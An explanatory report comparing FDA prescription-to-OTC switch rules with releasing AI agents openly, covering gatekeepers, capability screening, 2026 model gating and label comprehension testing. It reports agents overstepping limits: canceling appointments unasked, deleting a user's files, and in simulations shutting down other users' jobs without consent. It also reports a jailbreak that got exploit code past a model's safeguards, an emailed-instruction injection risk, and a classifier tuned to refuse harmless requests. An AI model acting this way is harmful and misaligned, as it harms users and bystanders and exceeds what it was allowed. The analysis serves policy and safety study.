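# Criteria for releasing AI agents directly to the public: what over-the-counter drug testing shows

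## What a gatekeeper does for drugs and for AI agents

In the United States, a company that wants to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that ordinary buyers can use it safely without a health professional supervising them. Developers face a comparable decision with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. They can offer an agent to anyone who signs up, or they can keep a gatekeeper in place. A gatekeeper is a person or body that must approve access or use before the user gets the product, such as a prescribing doctor or a company's IT administrator. The drug system is a useful guide because it requires companies to show that users can do for themselves what the gatekeeper used to do.

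### How American law came to divide drugs in two

Compulsory prescriptions are a twentieth-century idea. *The FDA and Plan B* (Reilly, 2006) finds that until 1938 Americans could buy any drug except certain narcotics from a pharmacy without seeing a doctor. Congress did not intend that year's Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to end this practice, but the Act required labels to carry adequate directions for use. Within two months, the FDA had begun to find drugs for which nobody could write directions that a patient could safely follow. *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's own history, gives the sulfa drugs (early antibacterials) as an example. New regulations excused manufacturers from writing directions for the public if they marked a drug for prescription sale only.

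Manufacturers therefore decided which drugs needed a prescription. According to Reilly, they restricted many drugs that people could have used safely without a doctor, because restricted drugs earned higher profits. Pharmacists and the public could not tell which restrictions mattered, and pharmacists sold many of the safe drugs anyway, without a prescription or directions for use.

The Durham-Humphrey amendments of 1951 wrote the division between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into law. Their sponsors, Congressman Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, were both pharmacists. Their original bill would have had a federal official, Oscar Ewing, draw up the list of prescription drugs. Drug companies objected to giving one official so much discretion. Ewing conceded to a House committee that he could put even aspirin on the list if the evidence at a hearing supported it. Congress replaced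 the list with a definition, and manufacturers continued to apply it to their own products in the first instance. The decision passed to the FDA in 1962, when Congress required the agency to approve all new over-the-counter drugs.

The definition is still in force in section 353 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*. A drug needs a prescription if people can use it safely only under a licensed practitioner's supervision. The statute lists three grounds: the drug's "toxicity or other potentiality for harmful effect", its method of use, and "the collateral measures necessary to its use". Collateral measures are other steps needed to use the drug safely, such as regular blood tests. Many dangerous drugs are on sale because doctors control their use, so the test is whether the danger would stay acceptable without a doctor.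 A nonprescription drug that carries the "Rx only" symbol counts as misbranded, so restricting a drug unnecessarily also breaks the law.

Almost every new drug now spends several years on prescription before its maker applies for a switch to nonprescription status. According to the FDA's *Prescription-to-Nonprescription (Rx-to-OTC) Switches*, the applicant must supply both safety data gathered since the drug went on the market and data showing that consumers can understand how to use it safely and effectively on their own.

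### What the prescriber does, and which studies stand in

Pollock, Bazaldua and Dobbie (2007), in *Appropriate Prescribing of Medications*, adapt the World Health Organization's guide for prescribers and apply it to several patients. One is a 29-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose blood pressure readings are high both at home and at work. A doctor who is considering the drug lisinopril for her has five jobs:

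- Diagnosis. The doctor establishes what the problem is and sets a goal for treatment, in her case sustained readings below 130/80.
- Screening out people at risk. Lisinopril is unsafe in pregnancy, so the doctor rules it out if she is pregnant or has no reliable contraception.
- Setting the dose. The doctor decides how much she takes, how often and for how long, and explains it to her, with a warning about angioedema, a rare swelling that needs immediate medical attention.
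- Monitoring. Follow-up blood tests show whether her potassium or creatinine has risen.
- Stopping. If she loses weight and her blood pressure comes down, the doctor may end the treatment.

According to the reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *American Pharmaceutical Association et al. v. David Mathews et al* (1976), a label with enough information might in theory make any drug safe, but a lay reader cannot absorb a mass of medical detail and then apply a practising doctor's judgment to it.

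Prescribers do this work unevenly. In another case that Pollock and colleagues discuss, a 70-year-old woman takes a painkiller that may have raised her blood pressure. A doctor prescribes a second drug to lower it, and that drug may have made her ankles swell. Gatekeepers also cost money and take time. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets companies add a check, such as an online questionnaire, where a label alone is not enough. The agency estimated that a consumer who no longer needed a prescription would save about $33.62 per purchase, with a range from $0 to $67.23. A fair case for or against open access has to compare unsupervised use with use under the fallible and costly gatekeepers that people have now.

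Consumer studies provide the evidence that buyers can do the gatekeeper's job themselves. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label. A self-selection study tests whether they can use the label to decide correctly whether they themselves should use the product. In an actual-use trial, people take the product home and use it unsupervised while researchers record what they do. In the slides *Overview of Proposed Rule*, FDA official Walther adds the human factors study, which looks at how people interact with the product itself.

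In self-selection, buyers do their own diagnosis and screening, and actual use covers dosing, monitoring and stopping. Buyers who understand the label may still get these steps wrong, and the FDA cautions that comprehension results do not predict behaviour. Even after a successful switch to over-the-counter sale, buyers have no doctor monitoring them. *Prescription to over-the-counter switches in the United States* (Chang, Lizer and colleagues, 2016) lists the difficulty of checking on people who use nonprescription drugs among the drawbacks for physicians, although a buyer in a pharmacy can still ask the pharmacist.

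### An everyday agent

Suppose a person gives an assistant access to their email, calendar and payment card, and asks it to arrange Friday's trip to a meeting in another city. The assistant looks up the meeting, buys a train ticket, emails the host with an arrival time, and cancels a conflicting dentist's appointment. A chatbot would have suggested a train and left the rest to the person. Google makes the same distinction for its product Tasks in Gemini, saying that a standard chatbot waits for a prompt, while an agent can work through several steps across a user's applications.

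An overreach action is one that goes beyond the task the user gave, such as canceling a dentist appointment without being asked. Some are much worse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, wrote on X that an agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that anyone can run.

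### Three routes to the user

Open release makes an agent capability available to any member of the public who signs up, with no gatekeeper. Meta released Muse this way on 8 September 2026, starting in the United States, with no charge for most uses. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that "anyone can use it out of the box". Muse closely matches the everyday example. The kinds of app it can reach include email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Users choose which apps to connect and how much Muse may do in each. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email or making a purchase, Muse asks the user for runtime approval, which is permission for a single action, requested while the agent is working. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine,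 and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Users can also see a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

A company can instead deploy an agent to its staff and put an administrator in charge of it. Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, an always-on agent for office work, as an experimental release on 2 June 2026. Before any employee could install it, their company had to enrol in Microsoft's Frontier programme for early features, configure a policy in Intune (Microsoft's device-management software) and sign an opt-in attestation. Scout has its own identity in the company's directory, so an administrator can trace each action to it, and it can reach only the resources the company has approved. Microsoft's own employees used an early version first, which loosely resembles how drugs are used under supervision before they are sold more widely. Microsoft also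 sells Agent 365, which lets administrators observe and govern many agents at once.

Vetted access limits a capability to users or organisations the developer has checked. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (1 September 2026) reported that Anthropic was offering its Claude Fable 5.1 model to everyone but restricting Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Mythos is a model that can power agents, whereas Muse and Scout are finished products. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) illustrates the danger by reporting that, in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI also limited unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted security researchers, government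 partners and corporate partners.

The underlying technology does not determine whether an agent reaches people directly or through an administrator. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business, and Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw's code. The two agents reached people within about three months of each other, but only one went through an administrator.

### Who does the prescriber's jobs

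Each of the doctor's five jobs has a rough counterpart for agents. The entries for vetted access are based on the nature of that route, but a developer's contract with a partner could divide the work differently.

| Prescriber's job | Counterpart for an agent | Open release (Muse) | Company deployment (Scout) | Vetted access (Mythos 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Decide whether a task suits an agent | User | Employee, within company policy | Vetted organisation |
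| Screen out people at risk | Keep out users or uses where the risk is too high | User; Meta's announcement describes no suitability check | Company, when it enrols and decides who gets the agent | Developer, before granting access |
| Set the dose | Decide what the agent can reach, and what it may do without asking | User, app by app; Meta builds in some approvals | Administrator sets the limits; employee works inside them | Vetted organisation, within the developer's terms |
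| Monitor | Check what the agent has done | User, from the activity record; Sentinel checks outgoing actions | Administrator and employee | Vetted organisation, and the developer if its terms provide for it |
| Stop | Withdraw access | User | Employee or administrator | Vetted organisation or developer |

On the open route, the user does all five jobs, with software helping on some of them. The software helps least with screening. A nonprescription drug label lists people who should not use the product, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention anyone who should not use Muse or any circumstances in which people should avoid it. Diagnosis is also harder than it looks from the table. Most nonprescription drugs, as the FDA notes, relieve minor symptoms or treat conditions that pass by themselves, so a buyer has one fairly narrow question to answer. Meta offers Muse for tasks ranging from sending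 an email to selling a car, so the user has to decide each time whether to hand the task over.

Unlike a drug company, an agent's developer can build in checks that run while the product is being used, as Meta has with runtime approvals and Sentinel. These could make up for much of the missing supervision. But an agent also changes over time in ways a tablet does not. Muse learns from conversations and keeps working after the user closes the app, so access that seemed sensible in the first week may permit quite different actions by the tenth.

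The administrator on the company route is a weaker match for the doctor than the table suggests. A doctor examines one patient at a time, while an administrator writes a policy for a whole workforce, mostly without seeing the individual tasks, and must protect the company's data as well as the employee. Some of the protection is also optional. Microsoft says sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off", which leaves the customer to decide whether they do.

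Mythos-style vetting serves yet another purpose. A developer that vets users of a hacking-capable model is mainly trying to stop them from harming other people, whereas a doctor mainly protects the patient from the drug. Consumer studies help little with this because someone who plans to break into a hospital's network may understand the warnings perfectly.

Before a drug can switch from prescription to over-the-counter sale, the FDA requires evidence that consumers can manage without a doctor. It is unconfirmed whether any regulator requires the same for a general-purpose agent. Neither Meta's announcement nor Microsoft's mentions such a requirement, or reports a study of whether users understood the agent's limits and chose sensibly whether to use it. This is weak evidence that no requirement exists, because launch posts rarely discuss legal obligations. Still, both companies present the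 decision about access as their own, much as drug manufacturers could before 1962. Their incentives are probably different, because drug makers in the 1940s earned more when doctors controlled access, while a company that has built its agent for "billions of people worldwide" has good commercial reasons to do without a gatekeeper.

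## Deciding which agent capabilities could be released openly at all

Before a drug company spends money on testing a label, it has to judge whether ordinary people could ever manage the drug on their own. It would not make sense to sell chemotherapy over the counter, however clear the label. Developers of AI agents have to make the same judgment about each capability separately, because one agent may both reschedule a haircut and move someone's savings.

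### What makes a drug a candidate

According to the FDA's *What criteria must drugs meet to be sold over the counter?*, nonprescription drugs generally treat conditions that people can diagnose themselves, can be used safely without a health practitioner, and have a low potential for misuse and abuse. *Regulation of OTC Medicine*, from the manufacturers' trade association CHPA, adds that the FDA requires a wider margin of safety for them than for prescription drugs. The margin is roughly the gap between a dose that works and a dose that does harm. If it is wide, an extra tablet usually does no harm.

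*Prescription to Over-the-Counter Drug Reclassification*, a 1998 article for family doctors, lists further conditions. The over-the-counter use should resemble the drug's existing prescription use, and patients must be able to monitor the condition as well as diagnose it. The drug should also have few harmful interactions with other medicines. Part of the evidence comes from the drug's years on prescription.

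A company can move some uses of a drug to nonprescription sale and keep the others on prescription. The FDA calls this a partial switch.

Some people think this bar is too high. The Alliance for Aging Research's *Empowering Consumers Reducing Costs Improving Health* (2026) reports that participants, who had heard from former FDA leaders and switch specialists, complained that the agency dwells on the harms of switching and overlooks what happens to people who cannot get a drug. The Alliance is an advocacy group, but the complaint would also apply to a screen for agents. A developer that counts only the harms of access will hold back some capabilities that would do more good than harm.

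### The same criteria for an agent

Most of the drug criteria have a workable counterpart for agents.

| Criterion for a drug | Question about an agent capability | Stronger candidate for open release | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin of safety | If the user or the agent gets it wrong, how much money is at stake, and can the user undo it? | Buying a refundable train ticket | Wiring savings to a new account |
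| Few harmful interactions | What could go wrong with this combination of apps and data? | Reading a calendar, with no way to send anything | Reading medical letters and strangers' emails, with the power to send messages |
| A condition people can recognise and monitor | Can the user tell that the task suits the agent, and check the result? | Booking a table for four | Preparing a tax return for someone who cannot read one |
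| Low potential for misuse | How much would it help someone who wants to do harm? | Sorting the user's own photos | Finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software |
| A record of prescription use | What happened when supervised users gave it the same tasks? | Months of logged use, with errors counted | A new capability with no supervised history |
| No close equivalent | Whom does the action affect besides the user? | Drafting a private note | Posting about a named person |

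Developers have more control over the margin of safety than drug companies do, because they can design limits into an agent. They can cap spending at $50 a day, keep deleted files for a month, or hold each outgoing email for ten minutes. A capability that at first fails the criteria for open release may pass once its most likely mistakes are easy to fix.

Interactions between capabilities are easier to overlook. An agent that can only read email is fairly safe, apart from the risk to privacy. If it can also pay bills, a stranger can email it instructions to send money, which it may mistake for the user's own. Users who connect one app at a time may never consider the combination.

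The criterion that users can recognise their own condition is probably the hardest for a general-purpose agent to meet. Most people know when they have heartburn, but a person who asks an agent to contest a parking fine may not know whether the agent's letter cites the right rule. The people who most want help with a task are often the least able to check the result.

Supervised use inside companies is the closest equivalent agents have to a drug's years on prescription, but it provides weaker evidence. Employees work under a policy, can call an IT department, and mostly give the agent office tasks. If the public would use it for different things, the evidence carries over poorly. Lisinopril also remains the same molecule, while developers replace their models every few months, so they would need to show that results from one version hold for the next.

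### A therapy chatbot with and without a prescription

Advisers to the FDA have already compared the two routes for a hypothetical AI product, discussing it first as a prescription product and then as an over-the-counter one. Craven (2025) reports on the discussion, held at the 6 November 2025 meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*. The FDA asked the panel to consider a device that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to imitate a conversation with a human therapist. It would treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who were not seeing a therapist.

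Members had doubts even about the prescription version. They worried about misdiagnosis and bad advice, and hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for children or for people at risk of severe depression and suicide. But some thought it could be useful before a patient could see a clinician. A prescription also at least made somebody responsible. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, wanted regular reports on the patient's progress "because I'm the one who wrote the prescription".

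Over-the-counter sale would remove that person. Goodman said the proposal "would make me very nervous" and would have tried to limit it to mild depression. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, noted that the chatbot would not call 911 if a user were at risk of self-harm, so the patient would have to seek help alone. The FDA also asked about versions that would diagnose depression themselves. Goodman replied that even experienced clinicians find major depression very difficult to diagnose. If Goodman is right, the product fails the test that people can recognise the condition themselves, and the risk of suicide makes errors especially dangerous.

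Panel members also wanted an over-the-counter version to be tested in randomised trials conducted independently of the developer. Ray Dorsey of the Atria Health and Research Institute asked for years of safety data on thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands would use the chatbot. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, asked what researchers should compare it with, since the alternatives include medication and going for a walk.

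The panel considered the same software riskier without a clinician monitoring its use. That concern also applies to agents, though the FDA may not have authority over them. Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America thought the over-the-counter version sounded more like a wellness app, and said the FDA would have to define what it counts as therapy. A depressed person might confide in a general-purpose assistant every night, yet such a panel might never review the assistant because its maker does not call it a treatment.

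### Honest mistakes and deliberate harm

Consumer studies measure honest mistakes by people who want the product to work for them. A fraudster who enrolled in one would knowingly approve each action and count as a success, so developers can't use high scores to judge the risk from users who intend harm.

The studies also miss harm to bystanders. If an agent sends a damaging email to a hundred people, an actual-use trial may record what the user did, but the recipients are not enrolled in it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes the "users" of an AI system, who procure it, from its "subjects", the people on whom they use it. Drugs mostly harm the person who takes them, although overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Agents routinely affect others, because sending messages and making bookings nearly always involve somebody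 else.

Developers need other kinds of evidence for these harms. They can study misuse by measuring what the agent can do and paying skilled people to attack its safeguards. They have to test agents in groups to learn about harm that builds up across many users.

### How developers and the US government held models back in 2026

Fear of misuse, especially hacking, led to several limits on new models in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners.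 Taking part is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A week later Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same model with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The arrangement resembles a partial switch.

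Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who got slightly past them would still reach only low-risk material. The company calls this a "safety margin". It serves a similar purpose to a drug's safety margin, but it also causes honest users to have requests refused.

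Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own, less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

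Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The government acted before OpenAI's launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) made the stronger claim that only customers approved by the administration would have access. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI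 described its position as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had been left with no choice.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the company released the model broadly on 9 July, only 13 days after the preview began.

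Neither company gave ordinary users' understanding as a reason for these limits. But Anthropic's response to the jailbreak includes a test that would help with screening agents. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
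- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain the technique.

A developer could put the same questions to a capability it is thinking of releasing.

### What gating cannot stop

How much a capability adds to existing tools matters because attackers can already get tools elsewhere. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a 24 November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. Attackers were running software designed for defensive security testing on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or through access that resellers sold illegally. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency did not think the tools gave a typical attacker any new capability.

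An earlier NCSC forecast called it almost certain that most cyber threat groups, apart from the most capable states, would concentrate on using or repurposing commercial and open-source models. A developer cannot withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, and cannot easily see what attackers do outside its own systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose others to avoid being watched. When access is illegally resold, checking the customer at sign-up does not reveal who uses the account later.

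The NCSC's warning is consistent with two explanations of why attackers used cheap models, so it does not show that gating is useless. If they couldn't get the strongest models, then gating is working at the frontier and giving defenders time to fix flaws. If the cheap models were good enough, then gating an agent that can do no more than those models mostly inconveniences honest users. Developers therefore have to compare each capability with what attackers can already get, and repeat the comparison as open models improve.

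### When everyone has an agent

Agents can also cause harm when nobody intends it or makes a mistake. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when people's agents compete for something they share. They tested up to five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios across four settings. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had their own agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not.

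Each request was within the models' abilities, but the users could not all have everything they wanted. Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams that could exchange messages:

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of work completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
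| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of changes merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The remaining setting is closest to an agent like Muse. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people used personal assistants to arrange a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one person made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. Poor timing seems to explain much of the gap. When a team completed an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that completed it in 94–99% of runs, depending on the model, but that agent could see the message when it acted in only 47–67% of runs.

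A trial with one user at a time would miss this. In the computing-budget setting, the researchers also ran agents for a single user with no rivals, and teams of eight and sixteen did worse than both these solo agents and the coordinator. Reports from individual users might mislead too. In the same setting, the GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and the user whose agent did this might report that everything had gone well.

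*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the group effect more cleanly. Each agent in a group of nine chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers added a number to each agent's instructions. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in another, but the full set of instructions across all groups was the same in both conditions. Agents running the model Sol chose option A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so testing them one by one would have shown almost no difference. But groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 for groups with the same number.

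A sensible warning can make outcomes worse when every agent receives it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told groups of 50 GPT agents that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not lock onto one road. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing populations of agents and reporting who ends up worse off.

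These experiments all used simulations, so we don't know how large the effect would be in real life. Paliskara and colleagues also did not test groups of people arranging things without agents, which is the arrangement that openly released agents would often replace. Some of the problems had simple fixes. When the researchers stopped assistants from checking out before reading their messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's result to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. But these fixes require somebody to control the shared platform or instruct all the agents, and strangers' agents may meet where nobody does.

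### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

People who want government to screen AI releases often point to the FDA. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argues that FDA-style review works best for applications, because an evaluator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. Base models, the general systems that companies build applications on, are much harder to review because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance. The institute thinks the way financial regulation handles systemic risk may be a better guide for these models.

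This argument favours reviewing a finished agent such as Muse, but Muse has nearly as many uses as a base model. A regulator could instead review one capability at a time, much as the FDA does with partial switches. Hacking is a harder case for the institute's approach because the ability comes from the base model, so a regulator that waited for a finished application might act too late. The institute also acknowledges that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition between drug companies, and quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who warn that licensing AI would bring technological stagnation.

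Londoño (2026) makes a different objection in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 may have been worse. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, through an established procedure that gives companies due process and some predictability. In June, nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", and the government's own language supports that description. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

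Supporters of the White House process could argue that publishing its hacking tests would show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to pass. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not withholding the reasons for a decision or denying companies a way to appeal. Londoño's further claim that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation has less support. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and it still had to withdraw the product. Its experience is better evidence of an unpredictable process than of retaliation.

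Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in statute. Londoño also wants Congress to write the rules, as it did for prescription drugs in 1951.

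## Testing whether people understand the warnings

A company that believes ordinary people could manage a drug on their own has to write a label and test whether they understand it. Nearly every application to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale includes a label comprehension study. This study usually comes before the other consumer studies, because people who misread a label are unlikely to choose or use the product correctly. An agent's warnings and permission screens serve a similar purpose, and developers could test them in much the same way.

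### How the study works

The method comes from the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). An FDA briefing document for its outside advisers (FDA, 2023) explains how the agency applies it.

The company first picks the messages that would do the most harm if people misunderstood them. For each of these primary messages, it sets a target threshold, the share of participants who must understand the message, typically 90% for the most serious. Secondary messages matter less and need no target. The company has to make these decisions before the study starts, since otherwise it could reclassify as secondary any messages people got wrong.

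The company then recruits participants, usually 300 to 600. Anyone who might pick up the box in a store can take part, whether or not they have the condition the drug treats, and the study's advertisements give no information about the drug. The FDA asks that about a third of participants have limited literacy, meaning they read at or below an eighth-grade level. Recruiters check this with a word test called REALM, because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads. A score below 60 counts as limited literacy. The FDA also wants companies to aim for a fourth- or fifth-grade reading level on the label.

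Participants read the label at their own pace and keep it in hand throughout, so the study doesn't test memory. An interviewer then describes hypothetical situations, such as a pregnant woman who would like to take Drug X, and asks whether that is okay or not okay. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks why. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it as the responsible thing to say. Interviewers record answers word for word, and the wrong ones help the company see which lines to rewrite.

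### The confidence-interval rule

A study's score is only an estimate of how the whole public would do. The FDA therefore looks at the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if researchers repeated the study many times. The lower end of the range has to reach the target. In the FDA's example, the target is 90%, so a lower end of 92% demonstrates adequate comprehension and 84% does not.

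In practice, a message has to score a few percentage points above its target, because the lower end of the confidence interval must reach the target. With 477 participants, it needs at least 443 correct answers (92.9%) to meet a 90% target. Small studies are very unlikely to meet that target, and even if every participant answers correctly, a study needs at least 36 participants.

The interval allows for chance but not for a skewed sample, and these studies recruit whoever is easy to reach. The rule is also hard to meet when a label has many primary messages. If each of 14 messages had a 90% chance of passing, and the results were independent, all 14 would pass only 23% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since the same people answer every question. Still, this is a good reason for the FDA's policy of treating thresholds as targets rather than "hard stops", with reviewers considering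 what each failure would mean for patients.

### Opill's seven missed targets

Opill is the first daily contraceptive pill on nonprescription sale in the United States. Its active ingredient, norgestrel, had been a prescription drug since 1973. The comprehension study covered 477 people aged 11 to 50, whom researchers interviewed by video in 2021. It had 14 primary messages, each with a 90% target, and seven of them fell short:

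| Message | Correct answers | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use if you have or ever had breast cancer | 84% | 80% |
| Ask a doctor first about bleeding between periods, if you haven't already | 86% | 83% |
| Use a condom for two days after starting the first pack | 87% | 84% |
| Use a condom for two days after a late or missed tablet | 83% | 80% |
| Use a condom for two days after vomiting or severe diarrhoea soon after a tablet | 85% | 82% |
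| After a late or missed tablet, go back to the usual time | 83% | 80% |
| Start the next pack the day after finishing the last | 92% | 89% |

The last message illustrates the rule, because it scored above 90% but its interval extended below 90%. The missed-tablet results are more worrying, because people who learn only the first half of the instruction may think they are protected. About 97% of participants knew to take the forgotten tablet at once, but fewer knew that they would also need to use condoms for two days.

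The breast cancer failure came from two lines on the same label, "Do not use if you have or ever had breast cancer" and "Ask a doctor before use if you have or ever had any cancer". Both apply to a woman who has had breast cancer, and many participants found the milder one. Several said correctly that she should not take the pill, but quoted the line about asking a doctor as their reason, and the FDA's reviewers marked them wrong. The reviewers argued that many people cannot quickly reach a doctor who knows their history, so they must be able to recognise an outright ban on their own.

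The wording is a likelier cause of this mistake than poor reading. Participants with limited literacy scored 83% on the breast cancer warning and the rest scored 84%, while girls aged 11 to 14 scored 96% and adults 79%. The FDA had advised the company to change the doctor line to "other types of cancer", but the company left it as it was.

Literacy mattered much more for the condom instructions. Among participants with normal literacy, 88% knew to use a condom after missing a tablet, compared with 71% of those with limited literacy. People with limited literacy made up 26% of the sample, below the share the FDA asks for, but raising that to one third would have lowered the overall score by about one percentage point. The main reason to recruit enough weaker readers is to see their results separately, because the overall score doesn't show the 17-point gap.

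*Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's application more favorably than the FDA did. It counts 703 participants, reports that nine of the 14 messages met the target and the other five scored at least 85%, and concludes that people understood the label well. The results differ partly because the paper and the FDA counted different people. The paper's total includes a second group, mostly people with a history of breast cancer. The FDA left out participants who had already discussed the label in an earlier interview, which seems right, since shoppers won't have had that practice. Its reviewers also rescored some answers. On bleeding between periods, the company's score was 93% and the FDA's was 86%, which changed a pass to a fail.

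The FDA had also told the company to treat "Opill is not a morning-after pill" as a primary message, but the company made it secondary, so it had no target comprehension rate. Only 76% of participants understood it. The agency still approved Opill. In a separate study, nearly all the women with a history of breast cancer correctly said the pill was not for them.

### What an agent has in place of a label

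A drug's essential warnings are on the outside of the package, in a format set by regulation. An agent's warnings are more scattered, with users perhaps seeing one when they sign up and then permission screens as they connect each app. Developers publish documentation about how a system works and where it fails, but much of it is too technical for most users. A comprehension study of an agent would have to cover whatever an ordinary user sees before handing over a task.

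Warnings for AI agents are harder to write than drug labels. Every pack of norgestrel poses the same danger to a breast cancer survivor, so the company can name that danger. An agent with permission to send email can send a birthday greeting or a resignation letter. Its developer cannot list every harmful case and has to warn about kinds of action, so users must work out whether theirs is one of them.

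Agents also change after people have read their warnings. The FDA may require a new study when a company proposes a new use for a drug, a new group of users or an important new warning. A comparable rule for agents would require a retest when an update lets the agent use a new kind of app, take a new kind of action, or skip an approval it used to request. Testing only the messages that changed would keep retests affordable.

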